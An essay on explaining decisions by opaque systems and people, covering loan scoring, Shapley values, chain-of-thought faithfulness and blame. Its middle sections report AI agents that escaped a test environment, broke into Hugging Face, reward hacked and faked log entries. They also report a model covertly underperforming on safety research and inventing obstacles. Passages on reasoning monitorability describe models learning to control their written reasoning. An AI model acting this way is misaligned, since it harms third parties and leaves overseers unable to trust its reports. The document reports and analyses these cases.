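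Some decisions rest openly on facts about groups. A car insurer charges young drivers more because they have more crashes. A careful young driver may resent this, but the insurer has priced a risk and has not concluded that he drives badly. In contrast, if the rules grant disability benefit to everyone who is unable to work, the benefits office has to decide whether each claimant can work. The fact that eighty out of a hundred similar claimants can work may be evidence about a particular man, but if the office relies on that alone, it has not really decided his claim.

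Loans fall somewhere in between. Nobody is automatically entitled to one, and lenders, like insurers, have to price risks. But the bank refused Omar a loan rather than charging him more, and if every bank uses the same model, the others will refuse him too. That makes it much more important for him to know what counted against him.

### Whether "I did my best" can be enough

Kiener's short answer for the lorry driver, "I did my best, but I failed", may satisfy the child's parents once they know he was careful. The same words would sound dismissive from an official who had just refused a disabled man his benefit.

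The cases differ partly in what people already know. According to Kiener, the parents may demand that the driver acknowledge his part in the death, describe what happened from his point of view, explain what precautions he took and reaffirm that he respects other people's rights. Once they know the facts, much of what they still lack can come only from him, and he can provide it in a few sentences. The man who was refused his benefit still lacks the facts, including what the system counted against him and whether it used the right records.

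The driver knows that something went wrong, because he was trying not to hit anyone and he hit a child. The official may not know whether he failed, because he may be unable to tell whether the man qualified for the benefit. He would then be apologising for a mistake he may not have made, and he could not correct it if he had.

It also matters that the office can still pay, whereas nothing the driver says can bring the child back. The claimant wants an answer partly because it might help him get the decision changed. If the official only expresses regret, he cannot take the matter any further.

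We can test this by changing both cases. If the parents suspected that the driver had been looking at his phone, "I did my best" would sound empty to them too. If the claimant had won his appeal and received his money, and an inquiry had found that an unforeseeable software fault had deleted part of his form, a short apology from the official might be all he wanted. So the short answer can be enough for a refused benefit and inadequate for a death.

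Kiener's claim therefore seems right within the limits he sets. He says the short answer is enough "when things are clear", and accepts that it is often unclear whether anyone was at fault. But opaque systems can keep things unclear, so the people they affect will often be unable to accept that answer.

After a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, investigators might establish that the engineers tested the car thoroughly, but not discover why it failed to detect the pedestrian. "We did our best" might then be a fair answer to the charge of carelessness. But if ten thousand other cars run the same software, the pedestrian's family will probably also want to know whether it could kill someone else.

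### What investigators could explain about the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI says the agents' actions were an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the tests.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) shows how much outsiders could explain afterwards. METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days in total. They had about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had sent one another on an improvised message board.

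These records showed much of how the harm came about. Many of the tests were impossible to pass in the permitted way, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. Roughly 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR had an AI system classify the reasons in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The system found that 97 were interested in how the tests were scored, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' records, and 21 in helping or strengthening the group. Many agents also wrote that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them.

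The agents had found a way to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected a grader to read their transcripts and reject those answers. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have got full marks with the answers they already had. Their false belief helps to explain the attack, which grew out of their continued search for ways to fool the grader.

METR could establish all this without tracing any calculation inside the agents' neural networks, but it relied on imperfect records. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had faked, though METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique. The transcripts were also far too long for people to read in full, so METR left much of the analysis to other AI agents, which often made mistakes. The agents doing the analysis ran on one of the two models involved in the attack, and METR could not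 rule out that they had misled it.

What the agents wrote may not show why they acted, either. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, investigated incidents in which Claude had attacked real systems during similar tests. It first reported that Claude appeared to have believed the targets were simulated, and later regretted making such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed.

METR could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, or why some agents thought that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to their tests. It also did not explain how training had produced agents that would behave like this. One researcher mentioned that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's requests, but METR did not investigate this.

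The cause in training may still be explainable. OpenAI and METR had agreed to leave that question out, and METR could not run new experiments on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access. An outsider who hears that a cause is unknown should therefore ask whether anyone has looked for it, and whether they had what they needed to find it. Even then, a search may fail. Anthropic searched its own models and training data for the source of the biased reasoning in its worst incident and found no definitive root cause.

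METR had earlier proposed a separate inquiry into the root causes of such incidents. According to the technology news site The Decoder, investigators would examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's countermeasures would address the causes. A full investigation could take weeks or months. Hugging Face could repair its systems without waiting for the result, but people who want to know whether OpenAI's next model will behave the same way have more reason to wait.

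OpenAI has identified some causes. Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* lists four, including "reward hacking", which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, and the agents' persistence when tasks seemed impossible. These causes explain the attack roughly as impatience explains speeding. They are useful, but they don't explain why the agents were so persistent.

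Hugging Face could also ask about decisions that people made. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, and OpenAI paused some tests but approved a restart on 7 July. Engadget reports that people first noticed the agents' improvised communication in May, but the leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about the message board. Somebody at OpenAI should be able to explain why they did not know, however little anyone understands about the agents' networks.

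### Which answers opacity rules out

Da Silva's condition is most plausible if we apply it to each demand separately. If Omar demands an explanation of the output, a true black box rules out a full account of what counted against him and how heavily, but it may still allow a partial one. The bank can correct the debt in his file and run the model again. If the model now accepts him, the bank can tell him that the debt made the difference, even if it cannot say why the debt outweighed his salary.

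Opacity is much less of an obstacle when people are asked why they relied on a system, since they can still say what they tested and why they chose it. But a truthful answer may still be a bad one. A benefits office could say that it followed a model because the model was cheap and usually right, although nobody had decided whether the claimant was able to work.

When someone asks how the harm happened, opacity may hide why training produced a system that makes a certain kind of mistake, and so whether the mistake will recur. Much of the rest of the explanation depends on what records people have kept. OpenAI's agents left a long written record, but a model that returns only a score leaves almost none. The bank would have to save Omar's file as it was that day, the version of the model it used, and a note of what the officer did next. Without these records, it might be unable to explain why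 it refused him, even if the model were a formula anyone could follow.

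## Whether explanations from AI systems, and from people, give the real grounds

Good records let a bank rerun an old file, but someone still has to turn the results into an explanation. Computer scientists have methods for this, and some newer models write their own explanations. Either kind may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not report what produced the decision. A loan officer's explanation can be unfaithful too, so some philosophers think it unfair to expect more of the machine than of the officer.

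### How to divide a score between two facts

Suppose a bank's model gives an applicant called Samuel a score of 70, and the bank refuses everyone who scores 50 or more. The bank compares him with a reference applicant, a typical customer who scores 20. Their files differ only in that Samuel earns less and lives in a different postcode. Changing only the reference applicant's income to match Samuel's raises her score to 30, and so does changing only her postcode. Changing both raises it to 70.

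Feature attribution methods divide an output among the facts behind it. One of the best known uses Shapley values, named after Lloyd Shapley, who worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's earnings among its members. To explain an applicant's score, a bank starts with a reference applicant, changes one fact at a time to match the real applicant, notes how far the score moves, and averages each fact's effect over every possible order.

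| Order of changes | Points added by income | Points added by postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 30 − 20 = 10 | 70 − 30 = 40 |
| Postcode first | 70 − 30 = 40 | 30 − 20 = 10 |
| Average | 25 | 25 |

The two averages add up to the 50 points that separate Samuel from the reference applicant. But if the bank tells him that his postcode contributed 25 points, he may think it would have added 25 points by itself, when it would have added 10. Neither fact alone would have led to a refusal. Of the 50 points, 30 arise only when the two facts are combined, and the method splits those 30 evenly between them.

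A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different decision. If Samuel had the reference applicant's income or her postcode, he would score 30 and get the loan. This kind of explanation is more useful to him, since he may be able to earn more.

Samuel could not have worked this out from the Shapley values, because a model that would still refuse him after a pay rise can produce the same values. Imagine a model that gives a score of 60 for either fact alone and 70 for both. Whichever fact is counted first adds 40 points and the other adds 10, so each still averages 25. But either fact is now enough for a refusal, so Samuel would still be refused after a pay rise, which would only lower his score to 60.

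The numbers also depend on whom the bank compares him with. Suppose it picks someone from his own postcode who has the reference applicant's income. She scores 30, so income gets all 40 points of the difference and postcode gets none. A bank could hide the effect of his postcode by choosing this comparison, without reporting any false numbers, or by giving him only the counterfactual about his income.

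Real files contain many more facts. A file with 30 facts has over a billion combinations to score, so software usually estimates the values from a sample. Some combinations describe people who could not exist, such as a 19-year-old who has worked for the same firm for 30 years, and the model's scores for them may mean very little.

Neither method shows whether postcode is an acceptable reason. An insurer that covers flood damage may have a good reason to charge more for a house by a river, but a lender that uses postcode may in effect be using race. The calculation could give the same result in both cases, so someone who knows what the decision is for has to judge that result. Herbert, the manager who needed to know which facts counted against April and how heavily, would still have had to make that judgment himself.

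### What models leave out when they explain themselves

Suppose the bank uses a language model that reads Samuel's file and writes out its reasoning before recommending a refusal. Researchers call this text a chain of thought. The model may write that his income is too low for the repayments, which sounds like the answer he wants.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) defines faithfulness as the extent to which a model's written steps match the reasoning it actually used. That reasoning is hard to observe directly, so researchers usually look for inconsistencies. For example, they might ask a model whether one river is longer than another, then separately ask whether the second is longer than the first. If the model answers yes both times and gives a different argument each time, at least one of the arguments probably did not produce its answer. The paper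 found unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions, without planting anything to mislead the models. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

Other researchers plant a hint in the question and, if it changes the model's answer, check whether the written reasoning mentions it. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers ran this kind of test on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, using 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time, but helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A bank that tested only harmful hints might conclude that its model reports nearly everything that influences it. If the model's reasoning then left out Samuel's postcode, the bank might take that as proof that the postcode did not count.

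Researchers can also tamper with the reasoning by cutting it short, rewording it or inserting a mistake. If the answer stays the same after they spoil a step, the model probably did not depend on it. *Lie to Me* also reports that faithfulness depends on the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning. So a model that explains its puzzle answers faithfully may not do the same with loan files.

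In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced the calculations Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59, and compared them with the model's own explanation. One set of calculations estimated the size of the sum. Another produced its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. But when asked how it had found the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens.

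That explanation justifies the answer 95, and anyone can use it to check the sum, but it doesn't describe how the model got there. This hardly matters in arithmetic, because 95 is right however one reaches it, but it does matter for a loan. Samuel's low income might justify a refusal that his postcode caused, and if the bank cited his income, he would be complaining about the wrong thing. Readers of Anthropic's post *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, which accompanied the research, drew attention to another arithmetic example in which Claude settled on a number and then found steps that led to it, much as a bank might refuse someone and then search his file for a debt.

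Models may have some real access to what goes on inside them. Jack Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the internal activity that goes with a concept, such as shouting, added it to a model during an unrelated task, and asked whether the model noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best conditions. In some cases it did so before writing anything that could have revealed the concept, so it was not inferring the concept from its own text.

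In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word into a model's reply and then asked the model about it. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also planted the matching concept in the model's earlier internal activity, it was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for using it. This suggests that the model was checking something about its earlier state, and that its account of itself was easy to corrupt. A success rate of one in five is scientifically interesting but too low for a bank to rely on when telling Samuel why it refused him.

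### Whether written reasoning will stay informative

Written reasoning can be useful even when it is incomplete. METR learned a great deal from the notes that OpenAI's agents wrote while attacking Hugging Face. Researchers therefore also study monitorability, which is roughly how well an observer can tell what a model is doing from its reasoning or actions. A model that writes nothing false can still be hard to monitor if it leaves out the most important fact.

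In early 2026, OpenAI reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning when told to, and took this as a sign that they might also be unable to disguise it. Within months, a newer model showed much more control. *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, in Financial Express, reports that OpenAI tested the model, GPT-6 Astra, on more than 13,000 tasks designed to measure this ability. When the reasoning was of moderate length, the older GPT-5.5 altered it as instructed in only 1.7% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1%, but Astra did so in 60.9%. In some simulated attacks that succeeded, Astra wrote no reasoning at all.

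These figures measure only whether a model can alter its reasoning on request, which is different from disguising it unasked. But they do remove a reason for trusting the text, because an observer has some assurance that a model hasn't tidied up its reasoning when it cannot control what it writes.

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) measured how well models could control their written reasoning and how much they could do without it. Models became better at working without written reasoning when their initial training made them better at predicting text, and after some changes to their design. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and training on text produced by other models could both make them better at controlling what they wrote. Wang and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies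 for monitorability, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

This finding is unwelcome because its first cause, better text prediction, is progress that every developer wants. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of the same link and calls on all the leading laboratories to publish their figures.

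Developers may be able to make a model's written reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) proposes extra training to do this without making the model much less capable. The training does not reward the model for satisfying a particular monitor, because the model might then learn to write whatever gets that monitor's approval. The paper accepts, however, that no training objective can guarantee that a model will not learn to manipulate its reasoning.

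### A model that invented obstacles

In August 2026, researchers at OpenAI noticed that Astra was doing poor work on some of their safety research. It added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist or that it had caused itself. One project, meant to measure sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days and then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

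In November, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. The company tested Astra on pairs of coding tasks, with one version presented as safety research and the other as research to make AI more capable. The code in each pair was technically identical, and only names, comments and documentation differed, according to *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* on the Chinese news site IT之家. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and about 16% in the other. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost the same on both versions.

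The researchers then looked for the cause in Astra's written reasoning. When they excluded open refusals, the gap was still 5 percentage points. When they also excluded every run in which Astra had written that it would withhold help, the gap was 4.7 points. It fell to 0.75 points only after they excluded every run that expressed even a brief ethical doubt. This suggests that ethical doubt is part of the explanation, but does not prove that it caused the poor work. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to obstruct safety research as part of a plan. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, thinks the simplest explanation is that the model found the tasks dubious but did not want to refuse openly.

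A researcher who asked why the work was unfinished would have been given a false reason. Reading the written reasoning would not have corrected it, because in most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, that reasoning contained no obvious decision to do less. The written doubts were a useful clue, but OpenAI learned that the framing mattered by changing only the framing. The bank uses the same method when it changes only the postcode in Samuel's file.

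Newer models have not solved the problem. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reported obstacles that did not exist. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work.

### How well people know their own reasons

Psychologists have long suspected that people are not much better than AI systems at giving the real grounds for their decisions. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by at a shop stall compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone said no.

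Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often have no direct access to the causes of their judgements and instead offer whatever cause seems plausible. Critics have pointed out that, in the stocking experiment, position may have affected people's choices indirectly. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that people probably looked at the stockings from left to right and compared each pair with the one before. Someone who said she chose the last pair because it was the softest may have reported her reason accurately, even though she could not know that the order had made it seem softest. Each person also saw only one arrangement, and nobody can discover the effect of position from a single choice.

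A loan officer who refuses an applicant in person may also not know the real grounds for the decision. One researcher has said that human credit checkers rely heavily on the first few seconds, and that a well-groomed young person has a better chance of a loan than an unshaven one. An officer could sincerely report that an applicant seemed unreliable without knowing that his unshaven face had given that impression.

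In a 2005 study, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only about 13% of the swaps at the time, and the figure was no more than about 26% even when the researchers counted people who later said they had suspected something. Most people explained a choice they had never made. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wore none.

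The researchers called this "choice blindness". The experiment shows that people can give fluent, sincere reasons that cannot have produced their choice. But the researchers had not asked participants for their reasons before the swap, so it does not show that participants would have been wrong about why they chose the original face. Participants also chose quickly between strangers' faces, and the choice was unimportant. Someone who has spent an hour on a loan file would probably notice if a colleague handed her the wrong one.

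Later experiments found that inventing reasons for a choice they had not made could lead people to prefer it. When participants saw the same pairs again, they tended to choose the face they had defended over the one they had first picked. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues asked people to rate political statements, then misled some of them about their answers. Many defended the opposite of their original view, and the change could still be present a week later, especially among those who had argued for the new view.

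### Whether AI faces a double standard

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use findings like these to argue that critics hold AI to an unrealistically high standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out their argument roughly as follows:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers.
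2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to demand this.

Zerilli and his co-authors point out that we normally explain people's actions by their beliefs and desires. We can say that Mary stayed at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house, without describing what her brain cells were doing. A judge can say that a defendant's youth counted for more than his record without being able to say how her brain assigned the weights. Appeal courts rarely overturn her view of whether a witness was honest, although it may rest on little more than his manner. They think that if such explanations are good enough for a prison sentence, an AI system should only have to provide the same kind, such as which factors counted and what would have changed the result.

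They want AI to face scrutiny. They think the standard should rise with the stakes, whoever makes the decision, and they would accept a stricter standard for AI systems that could become much more accurate and less biased than people. Other researchers, quoted by the British Psychological Society, go further and warn that society might be worse off if we demand more of accurate algorithms than of less accurate people, whom we only imagine we understand.

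Critics have replied that reasons are sometimes the wrong kind of explanation. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor had sent a false reading to the aircraft's automatic control system, which pushed the nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers had to know that the system relied on a single sensor. They would not have learned this from the explanation that the system believed the plane was climbing too steeply and decided to correct it.

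The crash shows that investigators need technical details, but we can still give Samuel a simpler explanation. The case also differs from human cases less than it first appears, since the critics themselves say that when someone swears at strangers because of a neurological disorder, we explain it by the disorder and not by his reasons. Their better point is that engineers can inspect and redesign a program, which nobody can do to a loan officer. People who build a system and could easily find out how it works have less excuse for not knowing.

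The critics also doubt that every system has reasons to report. A network that recognises dogs may rely on a complicated combination of pixel values that corresponds to nothing people can name. An explanation in terms of ears and tails would then be a translation, and nobody could be sure it was accurate. This is a serious problem for images but a smaller one for loans, because income and postcode already mean something to Samuel. Even so, a list of weights can leave out a lot, as his 25 points for each show.

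Hill accepts for the sake of argument that people and AI systems are equally transparent, but disputes the second step. Hill argues that human brains evolved slowly and work in broadly similar ways, so we know which mistakes and prejudices to expect even when we cannot see them in a particular person. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data, and may discriminate in ways nobody has thought to look for. A bank that knows its officers distrust people with foreign names can remove the names, but it may not know what information to remove when a model makes the decision.

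That is a good reason to examine new systems more closely before using them. But it doesn't help an applicant much that the officer who turned her away has a familiar prejudice. Models are also much easier to experiment on. The bank can run Samuel's file a thousand times with a different postcode each time. This test is harder to run on an officer, who would remember Samuel from the first time.

The psychological evidence supports one of Zerilli and colleagues' claims, that people's explanations are not a reliable standard for machines to meet. It does not show that unreliable explanations are acceptable from either. The bank could equally conclude that it should check its officers more carefully, for example by sending them matched files that differ only in postcode. Holding both to one standard would then mean that an applicant could expect a tested reason, whether a person or a machine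 made the decision.

### Whether a false reason can still be a commitment

Suppose an officer who uses no model refuses Samuel and says that his income is too low. The officer believes this, but he actually refused because of Samuel's address. His explanation is unfaithful because it does not give the real reason for the refusal. He has still told Samuel what he will treat as a reason, which a thermometer with a faulty reading does not do.

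Some philosophers call this "mindshaping". On their view, someone who says "I refused him because of his income" is partly describing himself and partly committing himself to act as a person with that reason would. If the officer lends to someone with the same income and debts the next day, his colleagues can accuse him of inconsistency. If Samuel comes back with a better job, the officer has to lend to him or give a different reason for refusing. The later choice-blindness experiments support this view, since people who had argued for a choice tended to stick to it.

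A related argument is that people's intuitions can rest on reasons they have since forgotten. An experienced doctor may make the right diagnosis at a glance and be unable to say how, but she may once have learned the signs one by one from teachers who corrected her. A network that has found patterns in old records has no such history. This difference is real, but officers can also pick up prejudices from the people who train them, and those prejudices will feel as natural to them as well-founded intuitions.

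Through mindshaping, people who have misreported themselves can become more predictable. Its defenders add that people seldom accuse each other of inconsistency, which they take as a sign that most of us live up to the reasons we give. This is weak evidence in a bank, because Samuel sees only one decision. He doesn't know what the officer did with the next file, so he couldn't accuse the officer of inconsistency even if it happened every day.

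The commitment also comes too late to affect the decision Samuel asked about. It may make things worse if an officer who invented a rule about income to explain one refusal now applies it to everybody. So a person who misreports what caused his decision can still commit himself to a reason, but he owes it to Samuel to review the file again if the real cause is discovered.

The software that explains a scoring model is usually a separate program, and its explanations don't change how the model works. If the software attributes April's rejection to her changes of job when her postcode caused it, then until a person notices, the model will keep using postcodes and the explanation for the next candidate may also be wrong.

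Language models are different, because what they write affects what they write next. A model that has given income as its reason may well keep to it for the rest of the conversation, and developers could train it to do so for longer. This would resemble the officer's effort to be consistent. But a commitment also gives other people a claim. If the officer breaks his, Samuel can hold it against him, and the officer may have to apologise or put it right. Samuel can point out a contradiction to the model, and it may produce an apology, but he can hold only people to account for what happens to his loan. This is why Sparrow and Flenady think a person must stand behind a machine's output.

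The bank can make the commitment in the model's place, and it can test the model in a way that the officer cannot easily test his own mind. Before it tells Samuel that his income was the reason, it can run his file through the model with a different postcode. It will find that he would have got the loan, so it cannot honestly leave the postcode out of its explanation. It can then remove postcodes from the model, look for other facts that stand in for them, and score him again. If the bank still refuses him because of his income, it has made sure that the model follows the reason it gives him.

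## What receiving or owing an explanation does to people

Suppose the bank has tested its explanation and can truthfully tell Samuel that it refused him because of his income. If an answer is good in itself, he should want one even though he still doesn't get the loan. If it is only a means to something else, it should help him get a mistake corrected or lead the bank to decide better. There is evidence on both claims, though few studies separate them.

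### Why injured patients sue

A British survey published in 1994 asked 227 patients and relatives why they were suing over medical treatment. Most had suffered serious and lasting harm, but the injury was only part of the reason. Many also complained of insensitive treatment and poor communication afterwards, and they considered fewer than 15% of the explanations they received satisfactory. They wanted to prevent similar incidents, to find out how and why the injury happened, to get compensation, and to make the staff or the hospital account for what they had done. The researchers concluded that a no-fault compensation scheme would not address all of these concerns.

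Everyone surveyed was already suing, so the survey cannot show how many patients received an equally poor explanation and took no action. *Standards, attitudes and accountability in the medical profession* (1985) reports that a spokesperson for a British patients' group said 70% of the group's clients wanted a good explanation rather than compensation. This figure has the same problem, because the clients had chosen to approach a campaigning group. Some may also have been reluctant to say that they wanted money.

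Some American hospitals have set up "communication and resolution programmes", in which staff tell patients when something has gone wrong, investigate it, explain what happened, apologise, and offer compensation where appropriate. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, a review of research, covers five studies of such programmes, three of which reported fewer claims and lower costs.

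These results are encouraging, but patients got the explanation together with an apology and often an offer of money, so we cannot tell which of them made the difference. Fewer claims also don't prove that patients got what they were owed, since a sympathetic conversation might persuade someone to accept less than a court would have given her.

Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025), in *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, argue that these programs mainly benefit future patients. Hospitals that investigate at once, instead of waiting for a lawsuit, are more likely to discover what is unsafe. If so, an explanation can be worth giving even when it does little for the patient who asked for it.

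### How the public weighs explanations against accuracy

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In one, 170 Americans rated how important it was that various AI systems be explainable "even if it performs accurately". The typical rating was 4 out of 5. They rated explainability most important for systems that review parole and least important for systems that organise photographs.

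In another study, 261 people rated the importance of explanations for systems that were right between 60% and 90% of the time. Their ratings fell only slightly as accuracy rose. People may value explanations for their own sake, or they may want them to help detect mistakes, since even a system that is right 90% of the time is wrong about one person in ten. To separate the two motives, researchers would have to ask about a decision that everyone knows is correct and that nobody can change.

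The researchers also asked 1,344 Americans to choose a point on a slider between a completely accurate but unexplainable system and a completely explainable but inaccurate one. On average, people leaned towards accuracy, and more so when the stakes were high, although high stakes had also made them rate explanations as more important.

One end of the slider described a system that is "not at all accurate", which is useless however well anyone can explain it, so it is surprising that people leaned only modestly towards the other end. Their answers do not show that the public would give up explanations for any gain in accuracy. A hospital has to decide whether finding 90 tumours in every hundred instead of 85 is worth losing the explanations, and the slider did not measure views on that choice.

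*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making*, which reports on citizens' juries, found that people may value explanations less in healthcare than elsewhere when they have to weigh them against accuracy. Jurors who favoured explanations said that explanations help people improve their future prospects and help others find biases in the system. Both are reasons to want an explanation for what it helps people do, and both apply to a refused loan.

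### How expecting to answer affects decision makers

Kiener and others expect people to take more care if they know they will have to answer for what they do. Psychologists have found some support for this. People who expect to answer for the accuracy of their judgements tend to examine information more carefully and revise their beliefs more readily.

Making people accountable does not always improve their judgment. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when accountability reduces people's biases, has no effect on them, or makes them worse. Hall (2015) cites the review as evidence that accountability can both reduce and amplify bias, and mentions other studies that link accountability to wasted resources, flawed performance reviews and more stereotyping of older people.

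Both could happen at the bank. If an officer knows before he opens a file that someone may question his reasoning, but doesn't know what she will ask, he has good reason to consider the arguments for and against the loan. If he learns this only after refusing the loan, he has more reason to look for arguments that defend the refusal. And if he answers only to a manager who hates bad debts, he can refuse every doubtful applicant and always have an explanation the manager will accept.

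*Do the Right Thing* supports the last of these possibilities. In this experiment, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Being accountable sometimes led them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they had to answer to, rather than the most accurate information.

Hospital staff face similar pressures. Benjamin and Gallagher write in *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency* (2026) that 25 years of effort have shown how hard it is to make honesty about medical harm routine. People play down what happened, make excuses for it and hope it will be forgotten. A duty to give reasons may therefore lead people to improve their excuses rather than their decisions, unless the person asking can check the answer.

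### Whether explanations help people judge an AI's answer

A loan officer might decide better if he received explanations himself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether explanations help people tell when an AI system is wrong. They recruited people who had finished high school and gave them science and mathematics problems that most could not solve. Each person saw eight answers from an AI system, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for correctly judging which were right. Five groups of 25 people each saw a different kind of explanation or none.

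The published figures let us work out how often people in each group accepted right and wrong answers:

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 75% | 58% |
| The model's written reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

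Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. That is a little harsh, since the argument in favour of an answer increased acceptance of right answers more than wrong ones. But the group that saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers, 47% compared with 53% for the group that saw no explanation. A summary of the reasoning made almost no difference. The groups were small, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

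*Adjust for Trust* (2025) also found that the accuracy of people's decisions improved by 8–20% when researchers showed them arguments against an AI's answer only at moments of high trust in the system. Showing the arguments every time helped less, perhaps because people stopped considering them closely. A bank could show its officers the case against a score when they seem too ready to accept it.

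An explanation may also make decisions fairer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), 48 people made parole decisions alone, with an AI recommendation, and with both a recommendation and an explanation of its fairness. The explanations made their decisions fairer. However, the researchers used a random number generator to simulate the explanations, some of which indicated low bias and others high bias. The experiment is therefore evidence about how people respond to such information, and a bank would still need a reliable way to produce it.

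### Who gets the blame

Explanations might also change whom people hold responsible. In *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022) worry that people will think a system that gives reasons can deserve blame. They also worry that the people it judges will seem responsible for the outcome. If the bank tells Samuel that he would have got the loan with a higher income, others may think he could have changed the result, even if he had no realistic way to earn more. A company could exploit both impressions to draw attention away from itself.

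*Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three experiments, with 1,153 people, on some effects of explanations. In the first, an AI system rejects Taylor, an applicant for a software developer job. Some participants read no explanation, some read that she lacked experience, and others read that the system rejected her because she is a woman. The other two experiments used similar stories about a hospital.

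Across the three experiments, people blamed the system, its developer and the organisation using it equally whether or not the system gave an explanation. But a discriminatory explanation increased blame for the developer and, to a lesser extent, the organisation. Blame depended on what people learned from the explanation, which is encouraging for anyone who wants explanations to expose wrongdoing. The experiments did not measure how much people blamed Taylor, so they do not test the worry about Samuel.

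People sometimes blame the AI system itself. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) describes a case in which a user gives an AI system a harmless goal and the system causes financial losses by choosing a harmful way to reach it. Participants blamed the system more than the user.

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, studied who gets this blame when an AI system cannot be held at fault. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault for an accident among the victim, the company that deployed an AI system, the person using it, and the system itself. About 36% put some of the fault on the system in at least one case. The researchers then told everyone that an AI system cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

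In a case about a leaked manuscript, one participant first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI system. The second time, when the AI system could no longer be assigned any, the same participant assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the company and 45% to the user. The company's share fell even though it had deployed the system and the system's 15% had to be reassigned.

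In 73% of the judgements that had blamed the AI system, the victim or the user took on some of the fault that could have gone to the company. This is partly arithmetic, since the other shares have to grow when the AI system's share is removed. The figure falls to 27% if we count only cases where the victim or the user gained more than a proportional share. That is still worrying, because a victim who carries more of the fault may receive less money.

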